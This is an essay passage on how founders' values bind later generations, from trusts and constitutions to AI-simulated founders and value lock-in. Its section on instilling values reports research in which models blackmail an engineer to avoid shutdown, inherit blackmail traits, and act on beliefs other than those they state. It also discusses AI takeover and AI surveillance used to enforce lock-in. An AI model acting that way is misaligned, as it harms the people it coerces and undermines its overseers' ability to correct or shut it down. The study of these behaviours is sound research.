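Disputes over a founder's legacy often become disputes over property. In 1843 hundreds of ministers left the established Church of Scotland and founded the Free Church. Their first leader, Thomas Chalmers, made clear that they still believed the state should support religion. In 1900 the Free Church voted by 643 to 27 to unite with the United Presbyterians, most of whom rejected state support. The minority sued, and in 1904 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the majority had abandoned a founding principle and awarded the minority all the church's property. The judges had Chalmers's own speech as evidence, so a simulation of him would have added little. But the minority was too small to run hundreds of churches, and in 1905 Parliament passed an act that gave most of the property to the united church.

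In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges may not award church property by deciding whether a church has departed from its doctrine. A simulated founder's opinion on that question would therefore not help either side in court, however accurate the simulation was.

The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from the 1680s, is the traditional limit on how long the dead can control private property. In its traditional form, the rule voids a gift unless it is certain from the start that the right to the property will either become definite or lapse within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift took effect. For example, a farmer could leave land to whichever of his living son's grandchildren first became a doctor, but only if the grandchild had to qualify within that period. Without that condition, the gift would be void, because a grandchild not yet born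 might qualify after the period ended. The rule lets people control their property for roughly a century at most.

Many US states have weakened this limit on the dead by abolishing the rule for trusts or greatly extending the period it allows. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and Florida now allows a trust to last 1,000 years. Much of the motive was financial, since families could use long-lasting trusts to avoid taxes, and states competed for the business. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule.

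These changes would make a simulated founder more powerful. Trustees of a thousand-year trust will face many questions that its founder never considered, which they or a judge must now answer. A founder could instead direct the trustees to follow a simulation, which could keep deciding which descendants deserved money long after everyone who had known the founder was dead. Judges might refuse to enforce such a direction, but they could not rely on a general time limit to end the trust.

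Charitable trusts have long been allowed to last for ever, but under the doctrine of *cy-près* (from the old French for "as near as possible"), a court may redirect a trust's money to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. After the United States abolished slavery in 1865, Jackson's relatives claimed the money. One of his trustees, Wendell Phillips, wanted to use it to campaign for Black suffrage, while another, William Lloyd Garrison, wanted to help educate freed people in the South. In 1867 a Massachusetts court directed the money to education.

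Courts do not use this power simply because the money could be better spent. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left shares worth about $10 million to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. A decade later the gift was worth hundreds of millions. The foundation managing the gift asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but a judge refused in 1986 because it was still possible to spend it in Marin.

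### If a simulated donor testified

Suppose the foundation had offered the court a statement, generated by a simulation of Beryl Buck, that she would never have limited the gift to Marin had she known how large it would become. The judge would first have to decide what kind of evidence this was. The closest equivalent is an expert's opinion about what Buck would have wanted, because the real Buck never made the statement and it could not be her testimony. The other side could challenge how the developers built the simulation and whether anyone had tested it. A federal rule proposed in 2025 would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence. The Arizona judge who praised the AI version of Chris Pelkey heard it at a sentencing, where the rules of evidence are much looser.

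Even a perfectly faithful simulation might not have won the case. Courts look to what a donor intended when she made the gift, so a simulation of Buck as she was at the date of her will would be more relevant than one that had since learned more and regretted it. A simulation also could not have amended the will after her death, because a will needs a signature and usually witnesses. The judge refused the request because the original purpose was still practicable, which does not depend on what Buck would now prefer.

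A simulation could have mattered in the case of Jackson's bequest. His purpose had been achieved, two men who had known him disagreed about the next best use of the money, and the court had to choose. A simulated Jackson might have persuaded the judges to fund the suffrage campaign, though Garrison could have countered it with a rival version. The judges would probably have done better to ask which of the two uses would do more for the people Jackson had meant to help.

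### How long constitutions last

Nations often replace their constitutions, which can remove a dead authority's rules more thoroughly than judges can. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, report that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. Their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years for all countries since 1789. Lifespans vary widely by region. In a 2025 analysis, Brian Christopher Jones calculated an average of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada, and 15 for Latin America and the Caribbean.

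Jones also finds that many countries now replace their constitutions less often. Spain's eleven constitutions before the end of the Second World War lasted about 12 years on average, and the two it has had since have averaged 29. None of the 25 countries he studied in Western Europe and North America has written a new constitution this century. But he doesn't count amendments, and a country that amends its constitution often may have less reason to replace it.

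Simulated framers would have little effect on the most violent causes of constitutional replacement. In a 2007 draft of their paper, Elkins and colleagues describe ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions, and find that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. A president who wants to stay in power illegally, or an army that has just overthrown the government, is unlikely to consult the framers. Most constitutions also come from committees that few citizens could name, so they have no publicly revered framer to simulate.

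The effect could be larger where judges have kept an old text workable. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) describes a study of Norway by Ginsburg and Melton, who found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. They attributed the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution mainly to how easily Norwegians can amend it. The US constitution is much harder to amend, and Americans have relied more on judges to adapt it. If judges let simulated framers forbid such adaptations, the text would become more rigid in practice and the pressure to amend or replace it would grow, which could shorten its life.

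## Whether AI could keep an institution's values unchanged

Constitutions, churches and trusts depend on people to carry out their rules, and those people die, quarrel and change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman and published by Forethought, argues that AI systems could carry out the rules without these weaknesses. If this is right, the fourth premise of the lock-in argument could hold, and a simulated founder and the institution obeying it could stay the same for a very long time.

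"AGI and Lock-In" assumes human-level AI and makes three claims, each more ambitious than the last. The first is that an institution could store a detailed account of its values without losing any of it. The second is that, with enough investment, it could staff itself with AI systems that pursued those values until something outside stopped them. The third is that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power supported it. A company or church could store its values this way and perhaps staff itself with AI, but a government could still close it down.

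Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that all this is feasible, and accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution with an unchangeable goal.

### How a stored mind would hold a doctrine in place

Readers of a text have to work out how it applies to a new case. A stored mind, whether an emulated brain or an AI that had studied the founder closely, could work that out itself, and would not lose detail with age as human memory does. If a fault corrupts one copy of a file, comparing it with other copies shows which is wrong, and the chance that random faults corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Engineers can protect a running program similarly, by performing each step on several machines and keeping the most common result. Both methods work only if the faults are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside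 it, so the institution would keep copies far apart.

An AI system that works for years also has to learn, and what it learns may change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest that experienced systems should not have the final say. When a hard dilemma arises, the institution starts up the original mind, which has experienced nothing since it was stored, and asks it for a ruling, telling it only what the case requires. For important decisions, the institution can brief several copies differently and compare their answers. The systems that do the daily work try to act as the original mind would recommend. Supervisors that have seen less of the outside world check these systems, and the institution often resets them to an earlier state that it has tested.

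However, a freshly started judge doesn't remember its earlier rulings. Suppose a simulated founder allows a factory closure in 2040 on condition that every worker gets another job, and in 2060 the company asks a new copy about a similar closure. The new copy may contradict the earlier ruling if nobody mentions it, but if somebody does, the copy may follow it even though it would have decided otherwise. The institution has to choose between consistent rulings and a judge that past rulings don't influence, and the people who write the briefings will often make that choice.

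Automated staff would remove two common causes of change, succession and mutiny. An army of AI systems loyal to Stalin's stored values would not have backed Khrushchev, and it would not have aged and been replaced by recruits less attached to Stalin.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that values could be stored and that a dominant institution could be defended. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to those values, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid most causes of value change if it were willing to stagnate.

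### Handovers and majority votes

Some invented numbers show why they would rather not rely on human successors. Suppose each generation of leaders has a 95% chance of passing on the institution's values intact. The chance of ten handovers in a row without a break is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. This is how the chance changes with more handovers and more reliable ones:

| Chance that each handover is faithful | No break in 10 handovers | No break in 100 | No break in 1,000 |
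|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The calculation treats every break as permanent, although later leaders sometimes restore what earlier ones abandoned. Even so, a tradition that people pass down would need almost perfect handovers to survive a thousand of them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a group could accept an AI that shared its values only imperfectly, provided that the AI never had to make an imperfect handover itself. If each handover had a 95% chance of success, one handover to an AI would be far safer than ten between generations of heirs. Moving the same software to new hardware would preserve this advantage because it copies the AI exactly, but training a more capable successor when the AI became obsolete would be another handover with its own chance of failure. An institution that trained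 a successor every year would reach the table's hundredth handover within a century.

Voting among copies can make individual rulings more reliable. If each of three copies errs 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%.

Copies of one simulated founder lack this independence because they share the same training, collection of remarks and instructions. Voting cannot correct a misreading that they all share. A thousand copies of the Matsushita AI, for example, would all have had the same instruction to favour ideas like respect for people. If half of the 1% error rate came from shared misreadings, using three copies would reduce the rate only to about 0.51%, and no number of copies could bring it below 0.5%. The institution might also feel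 surer of a shared mistake because the copies would agree.

On hard questions, voting among copies of a simulation can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a yes-or-no question is so far from anything the founder discussed that each copy has a 60% chance of answering wrongly. The majority of three independent copies will be wrong about 65% of the time. Simulations built by different teams from different records would share fewer mistakes, but an institution that wants one official version of its founder has a reason not to commission them.

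### New facts and old concepts

Error correction protects stored values against damage, but not against changes that come from ordinary learning. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and rules of thumb mixed in with everything else people know. If an AI's values are similar, a new fact may change what it wants as well as what it believes. Restarting an AI judge from its stored copy removes the effects of experience it didn't need, but a judge stored in 2030 and consulted in 2330 would still have to learn a lot of history before it could rule on anything important.

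The concepts a founder used to express a value can also stop fitting the world. Exodus forbids Jews to kindle a fire on the Sabbath. When electric lighting arrived, many rabbis compared switching on an incandescent bulb to kindling, because its metal filament glows with heat. An LED has no such filament, so that reasoning does not obviously cover it, and rabbis who forbid switching one on usually give other reasons. The rule's wording has not changed, but the word "fire" no longer settles whether the rule applies. An institution could ask a stored copy of the author's mind which feature of fire had mattered, but the author may never have had a view.

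Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that in such cases a central interpreter could make a judgment call that the rest of the institution then follows. This would prevent branches from developing different doctrines. But the institution would then be preserving, in part, the interpreter's choice rather than the founder's values, and after enough such choices the doctrine might be very stable but quite unlike the original.

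An institution that feared this could refuse to learn. It could train simple AI systems to recognise troubling arguments and keep them away from other AI systems, and could settle dilemmas with safe but second-rate options. It could also stop philosophical inquiry, and even technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that values which would prove incoherent on reflection might survive this way because nobody reflected on them. However, a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

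They also concede that if all institutions that keep thinking about ethics eventually reach similar conclusions, only those that refuse to think about it could lock in widely different values. They hope that few would refuse. An institution that had stopped all change would face few new dilemmas, so it would have little use for a simulated founder. The simulation is most useful to an institution that still faces open questions, but the values of such an institution are also the hardest to keep fixed.

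### Rivals and factions

An institution that refuses to learn may lose to rivals that keep learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply partly that an AI with almost any goal could in principle use the best available technology to pursue it, whereas a human organisation with unusual values may struggle to recruit good staff. This reply is less convincing when the founder's values concern which methods to use. Even with loyal AI systems, for example, a Christian Science church committed to healing through prayer could not adopt hospitals' medicine to compete with them without giving up that commitment.

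Their other reply assumes that the institution is already dominant. It could then prevent rivals from building comparable armies, acquiring weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found their own civilisation. In the extreme case, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. They estimated in 2023 that chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and expected the price to fall, so a very rich society could afford this without much difficulty. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single successful attack might do more damage if one institution controlled everything.

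Dominance would solve the problem of rivals, but people would first have to agree, or be forced, to hand power to one set of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider agreement a much bigger obstacle than cost. They suggest that groups with different values might design AI systems to enforce a compromise, since each side could then trust the other to keep its word. A founder's heirs may find this harder than strangers would. Both factions of the Shiv Sena claimed to be Bal Thackeray's true followers, and neither could easily compromise on what he had believed.

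Factions could also develop after the values were in place. If every branch of an institution kept its own simulated founder, small differences in what the simulations experienced might eventually produce a schism. A single central interpreter would prevent this, but an attacker who quietly altered it would change the doctrine in every branch at once.

### How likely Hanson and MacAskill think lock-in is

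MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AI could make values permanent, partly because software need not die. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that firms, clubs, cities and nations can already outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that although software doesn't age, programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly as the systems around it change. He also doubts that an AI's values would be in a separate part of its design, unaffected by everything else it learned.

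Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree with Hanson that values and knowledge may be mixed together, but they think resets, supervision and testing could make up for it. Hanson's examples are weaker evidence against such a system than they first appear, since firms and nations change largely because their people do. One reader replied to Hanson that firms do age, partly because their founders leave. A simulated founder is meant to prevent that. But firms also change because their customers and competitors do, and a simulated founder wouldn't stop that.

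Hanson concludes that lock-in would require some power to take over the world while keeping its own values stable. The only route to this he sees in MacAskill's book is a single AI improving itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, and he has long been sceptical of that. He worries more about MacAskill's remedy, which is for humanity to delay irreversible decisions while it reflects on its values, perhaps for centuries, and to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson thinks any authority strong enough to enforce this could itself lock in whatever values were popular at the time.

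Like Hanson, Holden Karnofsky found the case for lock-in incomplete. He had made a similar case on his blog Cold Takes, and admitted in 2021 that his treatment of the subject was "pretty hand-wavy". Two years later, *AGI and Lock-in* supplied much of the missing detail, though mostly about whether lock-in is possible.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, August 2025), MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will affect the course of civilisation for as long as it lasts. He accepts that values have constantly changed, but compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and still ends with the ball in one slot. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

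His argument no longer depends on one AI advancing much faster than the others. A country or an alliance with a small lead in AI might turn it into dominance. Even without a dominant power, weapons technology might favour defenders so strongly that every country could keep its territory and values for ever. Leaders might stop dying of old age, and people might design their successors to share their views. A dictator who could design people this way would not need to watch the population, because nobody would want to rebel.

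MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way entrenchment can grow into lock-in. For example, a government secures itself for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. It would need 17 such periods to pass a million years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 42%. A dynasty of human rulers with the same chance at every handover, one every 25 years, would face about 40,000 handovers and would almost certainly fail. The government's advantage depends on the risk per year halving with each period, and nothing guarantees that it could keep achieving that.

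Hanson is right that an immortal mind is not enough to keep an institution's values unchanged. His doubts apply most strongly to simulated founders in companies and churches, which have no prospect of dominating anyone, and less to a state with a lead in AI. He was also writing in 2022, before AI systems could do much AI research, and their progress since then makes a rapid takeover somewhat easier to imagine.

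### Instilling values in present models

The argument depends on developers being able to give an AI lasting values. Recent research is somewhat encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

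They tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, although in these the user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better than the others in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of this material concerned blackmail.

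This suggests that a record of the founder's reasons would be more useful for building a simulated founder than a longer list of rulings. It also suggests that training a simulation to give the approved answer to every question its developers can think of would prepare it poorly for questions they did not anticipate. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on situations like those in a test can hide a problem without solving it.

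However, they also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that training had tied its good behaviour partly to the Claude character. If a company had a commercial model play its founder, the simulation might therefore lack some of the values that the model's developer instilled. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a simulation might describe a founder's beliefs accurately but act on different ones when making decisions for the institution.

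Such improvements do not always carry over to new contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found large differences between training methods. But an institution with a simulated founder would need the training to work in contexts that nobody had yet imagined.

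There is even less evidence that values last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitutional documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. However, that round rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training had also encouraged. A harder test would be to train the model for a long time on something unrelated, such as running a business, and then measure how much of the benefit remained.

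In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise the training themselves. Their automated researchers reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it more plausible that AI systems could one day maintain the values of other AI systems. But while deception and flattery have public benchmarks, there is no benchmark for what a dead founder would have said about a new question. Anthropic adds that the study didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive training on other tasks.

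Companies often train new AI models partly on answers written by older ones, so some traits pass to the new model whether or not developers want them to. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two faults in a version of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the older model that had written such answers. Having a different model answer some small sets of questions removed the faults, but deleting those questions did not. Nobody yet knows exactly which examples transmit a trait. An institution could find the persistence of such traits reassuring, but it would have trouble ensuring that the new model inherited only the founder's.

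Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hoped that supervisors could detect drift by inspecting an AI's internal workings. Researchers have since scaled back their goals. Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed to understand models completely, now prioritizes more immediate safety problems, Lindsey reports. Google DeepMind's team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without it. Research on what causes drift has only recently become quantitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

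None of this shows that AI can't have lasting values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) described most current models as "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about later ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider an easier problem than the one AI developers face. A dominant institution could do three things that a company with competitors couldn't do for long: use AI no cleverer than people, accept slow and expensive safeguards, and ban better systems that it couldn't control.

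### Feedback between models and their users

Values might also become fixed without anyone planning it. Language models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users, whose later writing helps train the next models. Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), propose that this loop strengthens existing beliefs, reduces their diversity, and might lock in false ones. They tested this in simulations with language models and in records of real conversations with GPT models. In the records, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

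This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or prompt the same users to bring different tasks. The study covers a few years at most, so it is evidence that views narrowed but not that the change is permanent.

A simulated founder could create a smaller, tighter feedback loop inside an institution if members quoted its answers and those quotations were used in its next update. Each update would bring the simulation's answers and its followers' views closer together, whether or not either still matched the founder's views. If the simulation were never retrained, its followers' writing could not change it, but its answers would still shape what they wrote. In time, they might find it hard to imagine that the founder could have thought anything else.

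### What a founder adds to a stable AI

If AI can hold a goal steady, it can do so equally well for a written constitution, a treaty or a list of rules, so the argument for permanence doesn't require a founder. Someone who cares only about stability might avoid simulating a person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people's values drift in ways that serve no purpose, and that copies of one person could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. They expect a newly designed AI to be easier to control than an emulated brain.

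A simulated founder can, however, answer questions that an institution's written rules don't address. If a constitution doesn't cover embryo editing, an AI enforcing it would have to leave the question open or use its own judgment. A good simulation could use something closer to the founder's judgment, and so extend the founder's values into areas that a text would have left to later generations. How well this works depends on the simulation's fidelity, which is weakest on these questions.

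A simulated founder would also give an AI's rulings legitimacy, even if the simulation were inaccurate. Few churches would let an AI rule on doctrine for ever, but some might if it simulated their founder. MacAskill imagines people who can edit their own desires and make themselves want to obey a favourite religious teacher, and want to keep that desire. Presumably, more people would do this if the teacher could still answer their questions and thank them for their loyalty than if they had only a book.

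The simulation's legitimacy matters most before any lock-in, while people can still refuse it. Members have to accept it, write it into their rules and let it control money, staff or weapons. Once loyal AI systems controlled those things, the institution could keep enforcing the founder's values even on people who no longer believed in the simulation.

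## When founders' values should bind later generations

Slowing change does harm only when the change would have been an improvement. Among the American founders, James Madison was right about religious freedom, and the First Amendment, which he drafted, has stopped Congress from prohibiting anyone's worship since 1791. But Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina, who was wrong about the slave trade, persuaded most of the other delegations at the 1787 Constitutional Convention to protect the import of enslaved people until 1808, and the finished Constitution barred any amendment on the subject before then. A good theory of when founders should bind later generations would let those generations drop Pinckney's rule while keeping Madison's in force.

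### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy its income without using it up. Jefferson reasoned that when a landowner dies, the land returns to society, and heirs receive it only through society's laws. The owner therefore has no natural right to leave it burdened with debts. Otherwise he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson held that a generation has no more rights than its members and that no higher law governs its relations with the next, so the two are like independent nations.

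Jefferson used a table of ages at death by the French naturalist Buffon to work out when a generation's authority ends. He imagined a society in which the same number of people are born every year and live to the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are dead, so he argued that the law expires and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". The same method would give roughly thirty years for Americans today.

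Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws is no substitute for having them expire. A bad law that expires goes away without a majority voting to remove it. Repeal needs that majority, and Jefferson said the living often can't get a law they dislike repealed, because legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them and bribery corrupts them.

Pinckney's rule is good evidence for this. It expired 21 years after the Convention, and Congress banned the import of enslaved people from the first day it could. Jefferson, by then president, signed the ban. But his principle that laws should expire after 19 years would have ended the First Amendment in 1810 and, if it was renewed, every 19 years after that. One renewal would have been due in 1848, when many Protestant voters were hostile to Catholic immigrants.

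### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that a government revised so often would lose the respect that age inspires. Each revision would also breed factions, and the country might have no government at all if they failed to agree in time. If ordinary laws, and the property rights that depend on them, lapsed every 19 years, property would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over what came next.

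Madison also thought the living owe something to the dead. He argued that nature gave them the earth only in its natural state, and that they benefit from the improvements the dead made to it. He thought they could repay this only by carrying out the wishes that accompanied the improvements. Debts can benefit later generations too, as he thought the debt from the War of Independence did. By his test, the living should not owe more than the dead gave them.

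Finally, he argued that people who grow up under a law and do not oppose it have tacitly agreed to it. Without that assumption, he thought, even majority rule would collapse, since every new adult would first have to agree to be bound by majorities.

Madison's accounting gives the right answer in both cases, although he didn't apply it to either. Later generations have gained far more from religious freedom than they have lost by it. The people whom slave traders brought to America before 1808 received nothing for the burden that Pinckney's rule imposed on them. Tacit consent is a worse test, because enslaved people had no safe way to object, so their silence didn't show consent. Members of a strict religious community may face a milder version of the same problem. Madison still liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb on the living generation", which might otherwise burden its successors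 unjustly.

### Ulysses and the mast

Another defence of binding later generations compares a constitution to the ropes that bound Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens' song without drowning himself to reach them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Similarly, a people in a calm period might entrench rights that it expects to want to violate in a panic.

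Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over Americans' lives. As Kis (2009) summarises in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, part of Holmes's answer is that a group can't decide anything if its way of deciding is always open to dispute. By fixing the procedure, founders enable their successors to act together.

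According to Kis, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had three objections to comparing constitutional limits to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. First, Ulysses is one man who is lucid when he gives the order and mad later, but a later majority that disagrees with the founders may be just as lucid as they were. Second, his crew follow an exact order, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles. Third, panics are temporary, so a rule that only delayed decisions would be enough. Kis accepts the first two differences but thinks perfectly rational people could still choose to be bound if the arrangement makes correct decisions more likely.

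Waldron used an analysis of Ulysses by the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster, who later changed his mind. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. The remark fits Pinckney's rule well, because South Carolina's slaveholders were restraining opponents of the slave trade and had no temptation of their own to resist. Religious freedom fits the Ulysses story better, because every sect that might hold power accepts the same limit. These cases suggest asking whether the people who made any binding rule also gave something up.

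### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson doubts that AI will lock in values and worries instead that they will drift. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultures improve as species do, through variety and selection. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. If one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it through war, famine or disease. Today elites around the world share much the same culture, cultures rarely die, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson therefore expects norms to drift in ways that damage the societies that hold them. His main example is low fertility, which he thinks could eventually shrink the world's population and economy and stop innovation.

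If Hanson is right about cultural drift, later generations may need a founder's values to help them resist it. He notes in *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* that religions with sacred texts resisted changes in doctrine better than religions did before writing. He thinks surveillance and AI could hold norms in place far more firmly than those texts did, and that the main obstacle is a lack of will.

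But by "adaptive" Hanson means roughly that a culture lasts and spreads, not that it is good. His list of possibly maladaptive changes includes more democracy and less war. Abolitionists were also cultural activists, and people in 1800 could not have used his argument to tell whether ending the slave trade was progress or drift. Hanson would answer that a culture that dies out can't achieve any of its goals. That is a reason to care about survival, but not to assume that a founder's values ensure it.

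Hanson's forecasts are also uncertain. He suggests that fast-growing groups such as the Amish could dominate the world within a few centuries, but a reader quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* replies that such groups may well become more liberal as they grow.

Even on Hanson's theory, simulated founders would help only in some circumstances. They would restore some of the variety he wants if a thousand small communities each followed a different founder. If everybody followed the same founder, the remaining variety would disappear, and no neighbouring culture could take over if that founder's values proved harmful.

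### When the dead can give new orders

The First Amendment is 45 words long and doesn't mention tax exemptions for churches or prayers in state schools, so later generations have had to settle those questions themselves. An AI simulation of James Madison could rule on both, and on a new question every day, claiming the same authority for each ruling as for the amendment itself.

Madison's reasons for obeying the dead don't extend to new rulings from a simulation of them. People can tacitly accept a law they are able to read, but their silence can't show that they accept rulings the simulation has yet to make. The living may owe something to the wishes that came with an improvement they inherited, such as a donor's instructions for a hospital, but a ruling that software generates two centuries later was not part of any such gift. Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws would fail if an institution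 counted its simulated founder among the living, because the limit depends on lawmakers dying.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how Ulysses's shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer, they can rely on the order he gave beforehand. Suppose they also had a simulation of the calm Ulysses, and halfway past the island it told them to change course. The new course might be right, but the simulation would be using the authority of an order they had accepted to give one they had not, and they would have no calm Ulysses to check it with.

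At the SXSW festival in 2026, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, offered as a comparison what philanthropists call the dead hand problem, in which wealthy donors control how trusts spend money decades after their deaths, according to the American business magazine Worth. Worth extends the comparison to an AI version of a dead person that has a will, a brokerage account and instructions, which would be an economic actor and not just a memory. A donor's deed stays the same while its readers change, and courts can sometimes redirect the money, but a simulation with its own account could respond to each attempt to get around it.

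The comparison leaves out the company that built or hosts the simulation, whose role Gabriel raised on the same panel. A person talking to a simulation may feel that only two parties are involved, but the company is always a third. Trustees normally owe duties to a trust's beneficiaries, whereas a software supplier may owe them nothing beyond its contract.

A simulation makes a founder's rule harder to evade, which is valuable if the founder was right. A simulated Madison might have resisted clever readings that weakened religious freedom, but a simulated Pinckney might have advised on how to keep the slave trade legal after 1808. People often can't tell in advance whether a founder was right, so they should prefer the arrangement whose mistakes are easier to undo. That is usually a text, because later readers can reinterpret it if its author turns out to have been wrong.

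### Using simulations to help people change their minds

Some researchers hope that models of the past could speed up moral change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an AI trained on present opinion will repeat present mistakes, and that it might avoid some of them by learning how opinion has changed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to fine-tune two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model for each of nine centuries. These 18 models represented the people of their time. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and reduced the answers to 19 scores.

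They then set three tasks. In the first, an AI sees preferences from one century after another and has to keep up with them. In the second, it has to approximate the values of centuries it hasn't seen. In the third, the AI and the simulated people learn from each other, and the test is whether the people's values still move in the direction that history took.

Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches. One retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. The other extends the trend, so that if support for a practice had fallen from 80% to 60% between two centuries, it would aim for 40% in the next and 20% in the one after. Neither was clearly better. With one common training method, retraining on each century's preferences did slightly better on the first two tasks, even though the second tested prediction. On the third, extending the trend two centuries ahead did better, by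 39.0 to 36.7. With another training method, extending the trend did better on the first two tasks but damaged the models too badly for them to complete the third. The researchers call these results exploratory.

The historical models were a weak foundation because they were fine-tuned from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. Qiu and colleagues found that they had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Newer models that learn only from old texts, such as Talkie, would be a better starting point. Qiu also worked on the later study of feedback between chatbots and their users, which examined the third task's problem in real conversations.

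ProgressGym counts movement toward later centuries' values as progress, but Hanson might see the same trend as drift. An AI that had learned only the trend could not determine which view was right, because that requires a moral argument.

A simulated founder might contribute to such an argument by exposing a contradiction. In his 1789 letter, Jefferson wrote that the living are "masters too of their own persons". James and Sally Hemings, whom he held in slavery, were in his Paris household at the time. A simulation could present that sentence alongside his conduct and prompt members of a Jefferson society to choose which to follow. They could check both against the record, so they would not have to trust the simulation.

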